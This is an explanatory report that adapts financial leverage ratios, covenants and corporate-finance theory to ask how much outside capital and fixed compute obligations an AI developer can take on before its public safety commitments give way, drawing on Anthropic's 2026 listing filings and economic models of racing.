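# Leverage Ratios as a Model for How Much Outside Capital an AI Developer's Safety Commitments Can Absorb

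## What a leverage ratio measures and why lenders demand buffers

A leverage ratio compares the money a company has borrowed with the money its owners have at stake. Banks check this ratio before they lend, bond investors watch it afterwards, and governments limit how leveraged banks themselves can be. They do this because a modest loss that a company with little debt could easily absorb can ruin one that has borrowed heavily.

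AI developers now raise very large amounts of outside capital, meaning money from investors, lenders or business partners who expect a return but do not run the developer. Several developers have also publicly promised to bear costs for the sake of safety, for instance by holding back a new model. A developer might take so much outside money that it fails to keep those promises, much as a company can borrow so much that a small loss ruins it. It might be possible to detect this risk in advance with a ratio, but nobody appears to have published and measured one, so the idea is still a proposal. Judging it requires some basic finance.

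### Debt, equity and the arithmetic of loss

Debt is money that a company must repay on agreed terms, usually with interest, however the business fares. Equity is what remains for the owners after subtracting everything the company owes from everything it owns. Aswath Damodaran, who teaches finance at New York University, explains that lenders have the first claim on the company's cash and a payment fixed by contract, while shareholders come last and demand a higher return for it. He thinks that, tax advantages aside, this makes debt look cheaper than it is, because borrowing only moves the risk around.

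The debt-to-equity ratio is debt divided by equity. Suppose three companies each own assets worth 100 and each suffers the same 5% fall in their value. Leaving interest aside, the owners fare very differently:

| Debt | Equity | Debt-to-equity ratio | Equity after the fall | Owners' loss | Fall in assets that wipes out the owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 95 | 5% | 100% |
| 50 | 50 | 1 | 45 | 10% | 50% |
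| 90 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 50% | 10% |

All three companies lost 5, but for the company with debt of 90, that was half of the owners' stake. Debt also magnifies gains, which is why people borrow. A 5% rise in assets would have increased the same owners' stake by half.

Interest complicates the picture only slightly. The owners' profit is what the assets earn minus the interest on the debt. Dividing that profit by equity, and remembering that assets equal debt plus equity, gives

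return on equity = return on assets + (debt/equity) × (return on assets − interest rate)

With debt of 90, an interest rate of 4% and assets that earn 10%, the owners make 10% + 9 × 6% = 64%. If the assets earn 2%, the owners lose 16%, even though the business made money before interest. At a ratio of 1, the owners would make 16% in the first case and nothing in the second. Borrowing helps the owners when the assets earn more than the debt costs and hurts them when the assets earn less, and the ratio determines by how much. The finance textbook chapter *Return on capital employed and return on equity* uses a formula with the same two parts, but with the after-tax cost of debt. Teaching notes from NYU Stern, New York University's business school, use a version with the risk-free interest rate to calculate the return that shareholders will require. They add that the net effect of borrowing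 on a project's value is unclear, because expected return and risk rise together.

Analysts compute the ratio differently. Some count only long-term borrowing as debt, while others count every liability, including unpaid bills. Equity can be taken from the accounts (book value) or from the share price (market value). These choices can change the ratio drastically for an AI developer, though they may shift it only a little for a steel mill.

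### What lenders do about it

To a lender, the owners' equity is a buffer that absorbs losses before they reach the lender. In the company with debt of 90, the first 10 of any loss falls on the owners. If assets fall by 15, the owners lose their 10 and the lenders lose 5. Owners with little equity left also have an incentive to gamble, because they gain a lot if the gamble pays off and the lenders bear most of the loss if it fails. Economists call this risk shifting.

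Lenders protect themselves partly by charging more when the risk is higher, and AI developers already sign contracts of this type. The chipmaker Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of loan, from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, instead of cash rent for chips. Luis Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the notes carry 9% annual interest if Anthropic issues them in normal conditions and 13% if it issues them during what the contract defines as a "Breach Period". The interest is added to the debt each quarter, so Anthropic keeps its cash but owes more. At 9%, a balance with no repayments doubles in a little under eight years.

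A lender can also ask for collateral, which is property it may seize if the borrower fails to pay. Or it can refuse to finance a purchase unless the owners put in a minimum share of their own money. Bank regulators impose the same kind of minimum on banks by law.

Covenants matter most for the comparison with AI. A covenant is a condition in a loan contract that gives the lender rights if the borrower breaks it. Typical covenants cap debt at some multiple of yearly earnings or require earnings to cover interest several times over. After a breach, the lender may be entitled to declare a default and demand the whole balance at once, or it may waive the breach. Covenants are useful because a well-chosen one is breached while the borrower can still pay, so the borrower has to talk to the lender sooner than it would like.

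Lenders do not always insist on covenants. Around 2006, banks competing to finance company buyouts made loans with few of them. Critics of these "cov-lite" loans said lenders were giving up their early warning of trouble, while defenders said the terms just reflected borrowers' stronger bargaining position. Either way, the episode suggests that investors may not discipline a borrower they are all eager to fund.

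When leverage limits do work, they rest on three conditions:

- Someone can measure the losses.
- The losses fall on a party that everyone can identify beforehand.
- That party can act early, before the damage is complete.

A bank lending to a factory meets all three. It knows exactly how much it could lose, the contract sets the order in which parties take losses, and the covenants let the bank intervene. If the losses from the factory's failure would instead fall on strangers downstream, the bank would have no reason of its own to demand a buffer to protect them, even if it could calculate how large that buffer should be.

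### How AI developers raise money

When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, its finances became public. They include four forms of outside capital that put different pressures on a company.

The simplest way to raise outside capital is to sell shares. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Shareholders cannot demand their money back, so it counts as equity rather than debt. New shares therefore reduce leverage in the strict sense, by increasing the denominator of the debt-to-equity ratio.

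The ordinary leverage ratio may not fit safety commitments. More equity always makes a lender safer, but equity from outsiders could strain a safety promise because those investors expect growth. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring AI developers against catastrophe, argues that startups that fail to increase revenue as promised can stall and lose their investors' backing, so owners and managers probably feel pressure to keep the company alive even when its valuation is high. This is plausible, but the paper infers it from how startups generally behave and gives no threshold at which outside equity becomes a strain.

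Convertible notes sit between debt and equity because the investor lends money and may later receive shares instead of repayment. These notes can make a developer's accounts very hard to read. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was US$80.7 billion, and US$72 billion of it was an accounting charge for the rising estimated value of such notes, according to a Reuters report carried as AsiaOne's *Anthropic logged net loss of over $102b in first half of 2026* (2026), whose headline is in Singapore dollars. The operating loss for the same period was only US$693 million. A debt-to-equity ratio taken straight from those accounts would have worsened because investors valued Anthropic more highly, which raised the value of the notes. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, treats the notes as effectively converted and the loss as an artefact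 of revaluing them.

Some of Anthropic's investors are also its business partners. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files in the United States before it sells shares to the public, describes a class of non-voting shares whose holders are "primarily strategic business partners". These partners often sell Anthropic its computing power. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, notes that Amazon also booked a $16.8 billion gain on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. Partners can have influence even without a vote. Rijo reports that the exhibits to the filing allow Google to tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If a delayed model pushed revenue below a target, some of that money might arrive late or not at all. Anthropic blacked out the targets, so outsiders cannot tell how much revenue it could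 lose before missing one.

Long computing contracts are the largest item, though they do not look like financing. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Sebastian Herrera and Jeremy Kahn, 2026) puts Anthropic's promised cloud purchases at $475 billion or more, and at as much as $750 billion with chip leases. Anthropic owes much of the cloud money whether or not it uses the capacity, while its customers can often cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an amended filing a week later gave a total of about $895.4 billion for purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure.

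AI developers lock themselves into multi-year computing contracts mostly because the short-term commitments that would leave them free to slow down cost more. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the change mainly to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations and $5.0 billion of computing bought on short-term commitments. It told investors that such capacity costs significantly more than the same capacity under multi-year contracts.

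Fixed bills magnify gains and losses much as borrowing does, so leverage in this report includes other fixed obligations as well as debt. A developer with revenue of 100 and a fixed computing bill of 80 has a surplus of 20. If revenue falls by 5%, the surplus falls to 15, a drop of 25%. If the bill varied with usage, and usage also fell by 5%, the surplus would fall to 19, a drop of 5%.

The conventional ratio leaves out most of what Anthropic has agreed to pay. The full $42 billion of Broadcom notes is about 3% of a $1.5 trillion market value, while the $895.4 billion of commitments is about 60%. The larger figure is also misleading, because it treats payments spread over roughly two decades, which buy something useful in return, as a loan due now. Since the result changes twentyfold depending on which obligations are counted, the textbook banking ratio can't be applied here unchanged.

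A company can have large obligations without being in trouble. Mowshowitz counts $141 billion raised by Anthropic before the listing and $131 billion still on hand, a substantial buffer.

### What a safety commitment puts at stake

A safety commitment is a public promise to accept a setback, such as a delayed release, to limit harm from AI. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published framework for handling increasingly capable models, is an example. Extra safety rules apply if AI speeds up AI research beyond a level the policy defines. Rijo found that Anthropic warned investors in the amended filing that it "may imminently meet" that definition.

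Keeping such a promise can resemble absorbing a loss. If the extra rules delay a model by six months, its revenue comes six months late, while wages and computing bills fall due as before. A developer with plenty of cash and few fixed payments can wait. One that needs next quarter's revenue to pay next quarter's bills has a strong reason to decide that the rules do not apply. This is the case for thinking in ratios, and the three conditions hold fairly well here: the developer can estimate the cost of a delay, bears that cost itself, and can build up cash in advance.

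The lending analogy fits poorly when it comes to the consequences of breaking a safety commitment. Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026) observes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the prospectus covers catastrophe, job losses and rogue agents only as possible costs to Anthropic. Chakravorti's register of AI harms has 103 entries, many of them about people who never dealt with an AI company as customers or investors, such as a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged. These people have no contract with the developer, so they have no covenant to enforce. Shareholders do have legal rights, but the filing may not tell them much about the commitments. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic used it to play down its willingness to bear real costs for safety.

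Existing research comes close to the proposed ratio but does not define it. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) is probably the closest. It suggests grading developers on whether their commitments are feasible, and it lists insufficient funds among the things that can undermine them. It treats money as one factor in judging feasibility and offers no formula. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues for standardised disclosure of AI risks to investors, which any ratio would need as input.

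In the formal model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build on an AI model bear costs when it is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one. Competition among these businesses generally raises the provider's investment in safety. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a short race for dominance and finds that voluntary commitments lead to socially beneficial outcomes when peers or an institution can punish those who break them. The sanction plays roughly the role that a covenant plays in a loan. Both results depend on incentives and enforcement, and a developer's debts could matter by changing how much a sanction or a lost customer would harm the developer.

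Whether a ratio could work is an open question, and the evidence is scattered. Economic theory predicts when financing pushes owners to gamble, and studies of older industries can test whether indebted companies cut corners on safety. Developers' filings show what they owe and who controls them, while their record shows which promises they kept as the money came in. Share prices, insurance premiums and court awards indicate whether unsafe conduct costs a developer money. Banks have been required to hold buffers for decades and have found many ways around the rules.

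## How the ratio could be applied to an AI developer

To apply a leverage ratio to an AI developer, each of its parts needs a counterpart. If the cost of keeping a safety commitment plays the part of a loss, breaking the commitment corresponds to default. The match is imperfect throughout:

| In lending | For an AI developer | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the value of assets | Profit lost by keeping a safety commitment | The developer can escape much of the loss by breaking the promise |
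| Owners' equity, which serves as the buffer | Cash that can cover a delay | Money raised from shareholders may already have gone on chips |
| Debt | Outside capital and non-cancellable obligations | Most outside capital in AI developers is equity |
| Default | Breaking the commitment | Nobody has the job of declaring it |
| Lender | People whom an unsafe model could harm | They have no contract with the developer |
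| Covenant | A limit on some ratio, agreed in advance | No such limit appears to exist |

The weakness in the first row affects everything else. A lender only has to ask whether a company could bear a fall in its factory's value, because the company doesn't choose whether that happens. But a developer chooses whether to bear the cost of a delay, so a useful measure has to cover both whether it can afford to keep its safety commitment and whether the people in charge will want to.

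### Equity protects the company but perhaps not the promise

By the ordinary debt-to-equity ratio, a developer becomes safer each time it sells shares. Suppose the founders' stake in a developer is worth $10 billion and the company has borrowed another $10 billion, so its ratio is 1. It then sells $20 billion of new shares to outside investors, which raises equity to $30 billion and cuts the ratio to one-third. But the sale also raises the total that outsiders have in the company, including the debt, from $10 billion to $30 billion, which is three times the founders' stake. A lender would welcome the sale, but someone who worries that outside investors will press for quick releases would not.

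Shareholders might well put more pressure on an AI developer than lenders do. A lender earns the same interest however well the next model does, so it gains little from speed as long as the developer can pay. A shareholder's return depends on growth and has no upper limit. Shareholders can also exert pressure without demanding repayment, by voting against directors, refusing to fund the next round, or selling their shares and pushing down the price.

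*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that the capital behind AI companies "bets on speed" and will therefore not let them slow down. As an illustration, it cites an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. The estimate is evidence of large fixed bills, which would strain a developer even if all its shareholders were patient, but it provides little evidence of what the shareholders want.

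Some shareholders may even want a delay. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-maximising firms that choose how fast to develop AI, knowing that a disaster would end the profits of both. Both race when the danger is low, but when it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium because at least one firm would do better by slowing down. Investors in such a firm would favour restraint if they understood the danger. However, the firms in the model care only about their own profits, so a risk that fell mostly on other people would not restrain them.

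### Shares that work partly like debt

Some equity investors are less willing to wait for a return than textbooks assume. Investors in young companies usually buy preferred shares, which carry rights that common shares lack. Some of these rights resemble the terms of a loan.

A liquidation preference entitles investors to a fixed sum, usually what they paid, before common shareholders receive anything from a sale or closure. *Venture Capital's Hidden Leverage Problem*, an essay by the investor Kaletsky, gives the example of a company that has raised $1 billion in preferred shares and is now worth $500 million. Its common shares are worthless, just as they would be if the company had borrowed the $1 billion. Founders typically hold common shares, so they may be tempted to gamble when the company's value falls that low, which is the risk shifting that lenders worry about. For a developer worth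 many times what it has raised, the preference hardly matters.

A redemption right lets investors ask the company to buy back their shares after some years. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) studied 213 venture capital investments in 119 companies between 1987 and 1999. They found redemption rights in 78.7% of the investments, typically exercisable after five years, and judged them very similar to a requirement to repay a loan. The terms have since become rare. Cooley's *Q3 2026 Venture Financing Report* (2026), which covers 162 financings that the law firm handled, found redemption rights in 0.6% of them, or about one deal.

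The American company ODN Holding shows how such a right can affect a company before anyone uses it. In 2008, funds backed by the investment firm Oak Hill bought $150 million of ODN's preferred shares, with a right to have ODN buy them back after five years. A common shareholder later sued, alleging that from 2011 Oak Hill had made ODN abandon growth to build up cash for the buyback. The company sold two of its four lines of business, allegedly for a third of what it had paid for them. It paid Oak Hill $85 million.

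Richards, Layton & Finger's *The Frederick Hsu Living Trust v. ODN Holding Corp* (2017) explains that the Delaware court still treated the preferred shares as equity, and that even a matured redemption right did not make Oak Hill a creditor. Weil's *Frederic Hsu Living Trust v. ODN Holding Corp. (2017)* (2020) notes that a board can also decide it is best to break such an agreement and pay damages. According to Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Finds Controlling Investor's Cash-Accumulation Strategy*, the court ruled in 2020 that building up the cash had been fair and that pressure on the whole industry had caused ODN's decline, though it accepted that the strategy gave Oak Hill a unique benefit. So even if the law treats a claim as equity, it can redirect a company's cash years before the claim falls due, although in this case the common shareholders would have ended up with nothing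 anyway.

Conditional funding is probably the most relevant exception for AI developers. The investor promises a large sum but pays part of it only if the company meets a target. Kaplan and Stromberg found such staged funding in almost 15% of the financings they studied. In April 2026 Google agreed to invest $10 billion in Anthropic immediately and another $30 billion conditionally, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Amazon offered Anthropic $5 billion immediately and another $20 billion for reaching "certain commercial milestones", as ITPro's *Google once again ramps up funding for Anthropic* reports. OpenAI has also raised conditional funding.

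Neither Google nor Amazon can demand back what it has already paid, but a developer could lose the money still to come just when a delayed model has weakened its revenue. A late model would not necessarily cause the developer to miss every target, however. Rijo reports that the conditions in Anthropic's financing agreements include the delivery of computing capacity as well as revenue, and chips could still be delivered on time.

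Some contracts go further and transfer control. In 18% of the financings where Kaplan and Stromberg had data on boards, the investors would gain control of the board if the company did badly. One contract had a term much like a covenant, which gave investors voting control if earnings before interest and taxes fell below an agreed amount. These were small, young companies, with a median of $4.5 million committed per round, so the study can show what terms investors can write but not how often AI developers accept them.

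### Outside investors' share of control

One candidate measure is the share of votes that outside investors hold:

outside control = outside investors' votes ÷ all votes

The same simple calculation works for board seats, and for a listed company most of the data is public. It would identify a developer whose investors could replace its managers for keeping an expensive safety commitment.

However, investors' share of a company's votes can differ from their share of its board seats. In Kaplan and Stromberg's sample, investors held 41% of board seats on average but between 54% and 62% of votes, depending on how well the company later performed. Someone using the measure would have to identify which decisions matter for safety and who makes them. If the board approves releases and most shareholders cannot elect a majority of its members, investors' share of votes is a poor guide to their influence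 over releases.

Anthropic is organised roughly that way. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects a majority of the directors. A single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.

The measure also misses influence that doesn't depend on votes. In 2025 Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights, board seats or board observer rights, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google owns 14 percent of generative AI business Anthropic*. Google's contribution to outside control would have been zero under this measure, although Google also supplied some of Anthropic's computing power.

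Finally, a low score is not evidence that the people in charge care about safety. Founders with complete control might want to grow faster than any of their investors do.

### Obligations compared with cash

A second candidate ignores control and looks at what the developer must pay:

obligations-to-cash ratio = non-cancellable obligations ÷ (cash + short-term investments)

This is closer to what a lender would check. It includes the long-term computing contracts that the debt-to-equity ratio leaves out, and it doesn't change when investors revalue the company's shares.

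The ratio's main fault is that it ignores timing. Suppose two developers each owe $300 billion and hold $100 billion in cash, which gives both a ratio of 3. One must pay evenly over five years, or $5 billion a month. The other has twenty years, so it owes $1.25 billion a month and can wait far longer for a delayed model. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives a real example of payments spread over time. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion, but it pays only as they deliver the capacity.

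The ratio also leaves out revenue. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. A year later the figure was 55% of revenue, largely because revenue grew faster than the cost of capacity it had committed to in advance. A company whose sales are growing that quickly can carry obligations that a company with flat sales could not. But a safety delay may stop that growth, and the ratio would not change until the company's cash had started to run down.

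### The affordable pause

The affordable pause deals with both problems by measuring how many months a developer could delay new models before its cash ran out:

affordable pause = cash ÷ (monthly unavoidable payments − monthly revenue that continues)

A hypothetical developer has $60 billion in cash. It must pay $5 billion a month for computing, wages and other fixed costs, and its existing models would still bring in $3 billion a month during a delay. It would lose $2 billion a month, so it could afford to pause for 30 months. If its payments doubled to $10 billion a month, it would lose $7 billion a month and could pause for less than 9 months. The pause shrinks by more than two-thirds because the monthly shortfall more than triples.

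New equity can lengthen or shorten the pause, depending on how the developer uses it. If the original developer raises another $40 billion and leaves it in the bank, it has $100 billion and can wait 50 months. If it instead uses the larger balance to justify new computing contracts, and its payments rise to $10 billion a month, the $100 billion lasts just over 14 months. That is less than half the original 30 months, even though the developer has more cash and no more debt than before.

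Continuing revenue is the hardest number to estimate. Customers may leave for newer models, so assuming a constant $3 billion is optimistic. If that revenue instead fell by 5% each month, the original developer would run out of cash in just under 20 months rather than 30. With payments of $10 billion, the decline would matter much less, because the cash would run out in about 8 months anyway.

A developer could also make its pause look longer than it is. Promised funding that depends on revenue targets should not count as cash, because the pause may cause the developer to miss those targets. If $20 billion of the original $60 billion were conditional, the pause would be 20 months. Borrowing can also make the pause look longer. Anthropic's notes to Broadcom, for instance, reduce its monthly payments while the debt keeps growing. The formula would need a second line for debts that fall due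 soon after the pause ends.

In other respects it may be too pessimistic. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that serving customers, developing stronger models and safety research all use the same chips. A developer that stopped building a stronger model could use the freed chips to serve more customers, if it had them, or to do the safety work that justified the delay. It could also slow down instead of stopping. In Gan's illustrative model, cutting the share of computing spent on making models more capable from 50% to 25% delays a very advanced system by only about four months, from 18 to 22, because the stock of chips keeps growing.

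When continuing revenue matches or exceeds payments, the formula gives no limit, since the developer could pause indefinitely without running out of cash. This does not mean that it would pause. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will not slow the frontier on its own. He also notes that it had positive cash flow in the first half of 2026 and large reserves, so something other than a shortage of cash must explain that position.

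### When a commitment gives way

A simple decision rule can combine the ability to pay with the willingness to do so. It is this report's illustration, not an established model. The people in charge keep a commitment as long as

V + B ≥ w × C

V is the value the people in charge place on keeping the safety commitment, and B is the cost of being seen to break it, such as lost customers or departing staff. C is the profit lost by keeping it, and w is the weight given to investors in the decision. At w = 0, the people in charge ignore the investors' lost profit, and at w = 1 they count all of it. The other terms are in dollars.

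Suppose V + B is $4 billion and C is $10 billion. The commitment holds as long as w is no more than 4 ÷ 10, or 0.4. If C doubles to $20 billion, the limit on w falls to 0.2. A developer with w at 0.3 would then break a commitment it would have kept before, even with the same investors and the same people in charge.

The rule implies that commitments do not break at any single dollar amount of outside capital. Two developers could each raise $50 billion and face the same $10 billion cost of keeping a promise. If one sells non-voting shares with few conditions, w might be 0.1, so investors' losses count for $1 billion and the promise holds. If the other gives investors several board seats, w might be 0.5, so their losses count for $5 billion. That is more than the $4 billion on the other side, so the promise breaks.

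Outside capital can affect C as well as w. Extra funding that depends on revenue raises C, because a delay would cost the developer that money as well as sales. Fixed payments can also raise C, if a delay would force the developer to sell shares cheaply or borrow at a high rate. Cash lowers C. Suppose a developer short of cash has w at 0.3 and C at $15 billion, so investors' losses count for $4.5 billion and it breaks its promise. If it had first sold new shares, the new investors would have raised w to 0.35, but the cash would have spared it an emergency fundraising and cut C to $10 billion. Investors' losses would then have counted for only $3.5 billion, and it would have kept the promise. A ratio that simply added up outside capital would wrongly show the new equity making this commitment less safe.

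The value of w may also change during a delay. Kaplan and Stromberg describe a contract in which investors take voting control if earnings fall too far. Under a contract like that, w could rise from 0.2 to 0.6 during a pause. At a C of $10 billion, the developer would start the pause willingly and then abandon it.

B depends on whether anyone notices the breach and can do something about it. A board that breaks a contract with an investor may owe damages, but a public promise about safety often carries no penalty. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties, as Gan notes. If half of the $4 billion in the example came from B and the developer could drop its promise without anyone noticing, the highest investor weight the promise could survive would fall from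 0.4 to 0.2.

None of these quantities appears on a balance sheet. V is especially hard to estimate, because executives have reason to overstate it and outsiders can mostly only infer it from what a developer gives up. The rule also leaves out the founders' own shares. A founder with a large stake also loses money from a delay, and might break a promise even if w were zero.

### How rivals change the calculation

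Rivals can raise C without any change in a developer's funding. In Gan's model, labs compete for a commercial prize that depends on when each of them arrives, and funding plays no part in their choices. In the baseline, a lab would accept another month of delay only if that month cut its cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger of catastrophe, by 0.083. Without the contest, a cut of 0.0075 would be enough. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing on research, so these figures are not measurements, but they show how competition alone could make a delay much more expensive. A developer might therefore break a commitment after a rival's release, even in a year when the developer raised no money.

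Rivals do not always raise C. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. Suppose a firm now earns 100, racing would raise its profit by half, and a rival's progress would cut it by a fifth. If the rival stands still, the firm earns 100 by waiting and 150 by racing, so C, the gain from racing, is 50. If the rival races, the firm earns 80 by waiting and 120 by racing, so C falls to 40. Whether competition raises C therefore seems to depend on how much of the reward goes to whoever arrives first. In both models, a developer that waits while its rival advances has worse prospects. In Fudenberg and Koh's, it also earns less each month, which would shorten its affordable pause.

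Competition can also lower V, because a delay is worth less to the people in charge if it does little to reduce the danger. When one lab in Gan's model slows to the pace that would be best for all the labs together, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the safety benefit. Executives who sincerely value safety could conclude that if they paused alone, they would lose their position and achieve little. Such reasoning would fit Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, and nobody could detect it by measuring the company's funding.

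## What economic theory says about financing and risk-taking

Competition or an executive's own views can lead a developer to break a safety commitment however it raises money, so any effect of financing has to be explained separately. Economists have proposed several explanations, each based on a different assumption, and at least one implies that more outside capital would make a developer safer.

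### When financing changes nothing

The theory starts with Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller, who argued in *The Cost of Capital, Corporation Finance and the Theory of Investment* (1958) that borrowing changes how a company's profits are divided but not what they are worth. Suppose two companies each earn 10 a year. The first has no debt, while the second owes 50 at 4% interest, so it pays lenders 2 and has 8 left for shareholders. Someone who buys a tenth of the second company's shares receives 0.8 a year. They could instead borrow 5 at 4%, buy a tenth of the first company, receive 1, pay 0.2 in interest and keep 0.8. Two investments with the same income should cost the same, so the first company must be worth as much as the second company's shares and debt together.

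The argument assumes that there are no taxes or bankruptcy costs, that investors can borrow as cheaply as companies, and that everyone has the same information. It also assumes that a company earns the same profits whoever funds it.

Under these conditions, financing would not affect safety either. If testing a model for longer would raise a developer's value from 100 to 104, say by preventing an expensive recall, its investors as a group would gain from the delay, whatever mix of shares and bonds they held. If the delay would lower the value to 96, they would lose, and the developer would refuse it under any mix of funding. These values exclude harm to third parties, so the developer may still act unsafely. But anyone who blames outside capital for an unsafe decision has to say which of the conditions fails.

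### Gambling with the lenders' money

One condition, that the company behaves the same way after it borrows, often fails. Michael Jensen and William Meckling explained in *Theory of the Firm* (1976) that once lenders have agreed their terms, the owners may choose a riskier plan than the lenders expected.

Suppose a developer owes 80. It can test its new model carefully and be worth 100 for certain, or release it hastily, with equal chances of success and failure:

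| | Careful release | Hasty release, success | Hasty release, failure | Hasty release, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the company | 100 | 150 | 30 | 90 |
| Lenders receive | 80 | 80 | 30 | 55 |
| Owners receive | 20 | 70 | 0 | 35 |

Rushing reduces the company's expected value from 100 to 90, but the owners gain 15 because the lenders lose 25. Economists call this transfer of losses to lenders risk shifting. Without debt, the owners would bear the full loss of 10 themselves, so they would test carefully.

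The example produces a threshold that could serve as a leverage limit. The owners prefer haste once the debt exceeds 50, which is a debt-to-equity ratio of 1 if equity is valued on the assumption that they are careful. But the threshold depends on the gamble. If a successful hasty release made the company worth only 120, the owners would stay careful until the debt exceeded 80, a ratio of 4. To set one limit for all developers, a regulator would need to know what gambles each could take.

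Lenders can anticipate this. If they expect a hasty release, they will pay only 55 for a promise of 80 (ignoring interest), so the owners' temptation to rush reduces what they can borrow. A covenant that ruled out the hasty release would let them raise the full 80, which gives them a reason to accept it. The covenant might also protect the public, but only when haste puts the lenders' money at risk too.

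### Refusing to pay for safety

Owners of an indebted company may neglect safety even if they have no wish to gamble, because they would pay for any improvement while the lenders would receive most of the benefit. Stewart Myers described this problem, now called debt overhang, in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (1977).

Suppose a developer will be worth 120 next year if its model works well and 40 if it fails badly, with equal chances of each. A safety programme that costs the owners 10 would raise the company's value after a failure to 80. On average the programme adds 20 to the company's value, twice what it costs, so the owners would pay for it if the company had no debt. If the company owes 80, however, the owners receive 40 after a success and nothing after a failure, with or without the programme. The whole benefit goes to the lenders, so the owners refuse to pay for it. They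 would refuse at any debt above 60.

The lenders would gain 20 by paying the 10 themselves. A single bank could easily arrange that, but each of thousands of bondholders would have a reason to let the others pay. Myers pointed out another remedy, borrowing for short periods so that the debt falls due before the owners have to decide. An AI developer that did this would have to repay or replace its loans sooner, which would shorten its affordable pause.

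Risk shifting and debt overhang both require a real chance that the company will fail to pay its debts. In the first example, if the company owed lenders less than 30, it would repay them in full even after a failed release, so the owners would bear the whole loss and choose to be careful. A developer whose shares are worth many times its debts is probably in a similar position, even if those debts are large in dollars.

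### Debt and a reputation for quality

Customers often cannot judge a product's safety before buying it, so they rely on the seller's record. Maksimovic and Titman (1991) showed in *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality* that debt can make it harder for a company to promise high quality credibly.

Suppose a developer could save 10 by skipping tests that its customers cannot observe. A year later, the customers would find out and leave, costing it future profits worth 15. Without debt, the developer would keep testing. But if it has borrowed so much that its lenders have a 40% chance of taking it over before the year ends, its owners expect to lose only 60% of the 15, or 9. If the owners can pay themselves the 10 before the lenders take over, they will skip the tests.

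Maksimovic and Titman also found an exception. Debt may make a promise of quality more credible if the company's assets would sell for a high price after it closed. Suppose a company that protects its reputation has an equal chance of being worth 140 or 60, for an average of 100. It could instead cut quality, save 10, close down and sell its equipment for 95. Owners without debt would take the 105. But if the company owed 90, closing would leave them only 15, while staying in business would give them an even chance of 50 or nothing, worth 25 on average. Debt would therefore lead them to prefer the riskier choice of staying in business and protecting the company's reputation.

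The exception may not help AI developers much, because it depends on the company owning equipment that others want, and a developer cannot sell chips it only leases. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Anthropic's warning in its prospectus that it could be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to its needs if they change.

Reputation restrains a company only when customers notice a failure and care about it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests that lost trust could give developers a stronger reason to invest in safety than short-term competition implies. It adds that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, so the size of this effect was largely unknown.

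### Companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause

A company with no debt can still take too little care. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) starts from the fact that nobody can pay more than they own. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm loses $30,000, the same as if the harm had been $30,000. Lawyers call such a person "judgment proof" because they cannot pay a court's judgment in full.

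In Shavell's model, an injurer chooses how much care to take. Care costs x and reduces the probability of an accident, p(x), which would cause harm h. The best level of care for society minimises

x + p(x) × h

Suppose the law makes injurers pay for any harm they cause, which lawyers call strict liability. An injurer whose assets, y, are smaller than h and who is indifferent to risk then minimises

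x + p(x) × y

The formula contains no lenders. Too little care results simply from y being smaller than h.

Suppose an accident would cause harm of 1,000 and has a 10% chance of happening if the company does nothing. One safety measure costs 20 and reduces the chance to 2%. A second costs another 6 and reduces it to 1%. Society would want both, since together they cost 26 and prevent expected harm of 90. A company with assets of 200 would do neither, because doing nothing costs it 10% of 200, or 20, while the first measure alone costs 20 plus 2% of 200, or 24. Richer companies take more care:

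| Company's assets | If it must pay for any harm it causes | If it pays only when negligent |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Neither measure | Neither measure |
| 400 | First measure only | Both measures |
| 700 | Both measures | Both measures |

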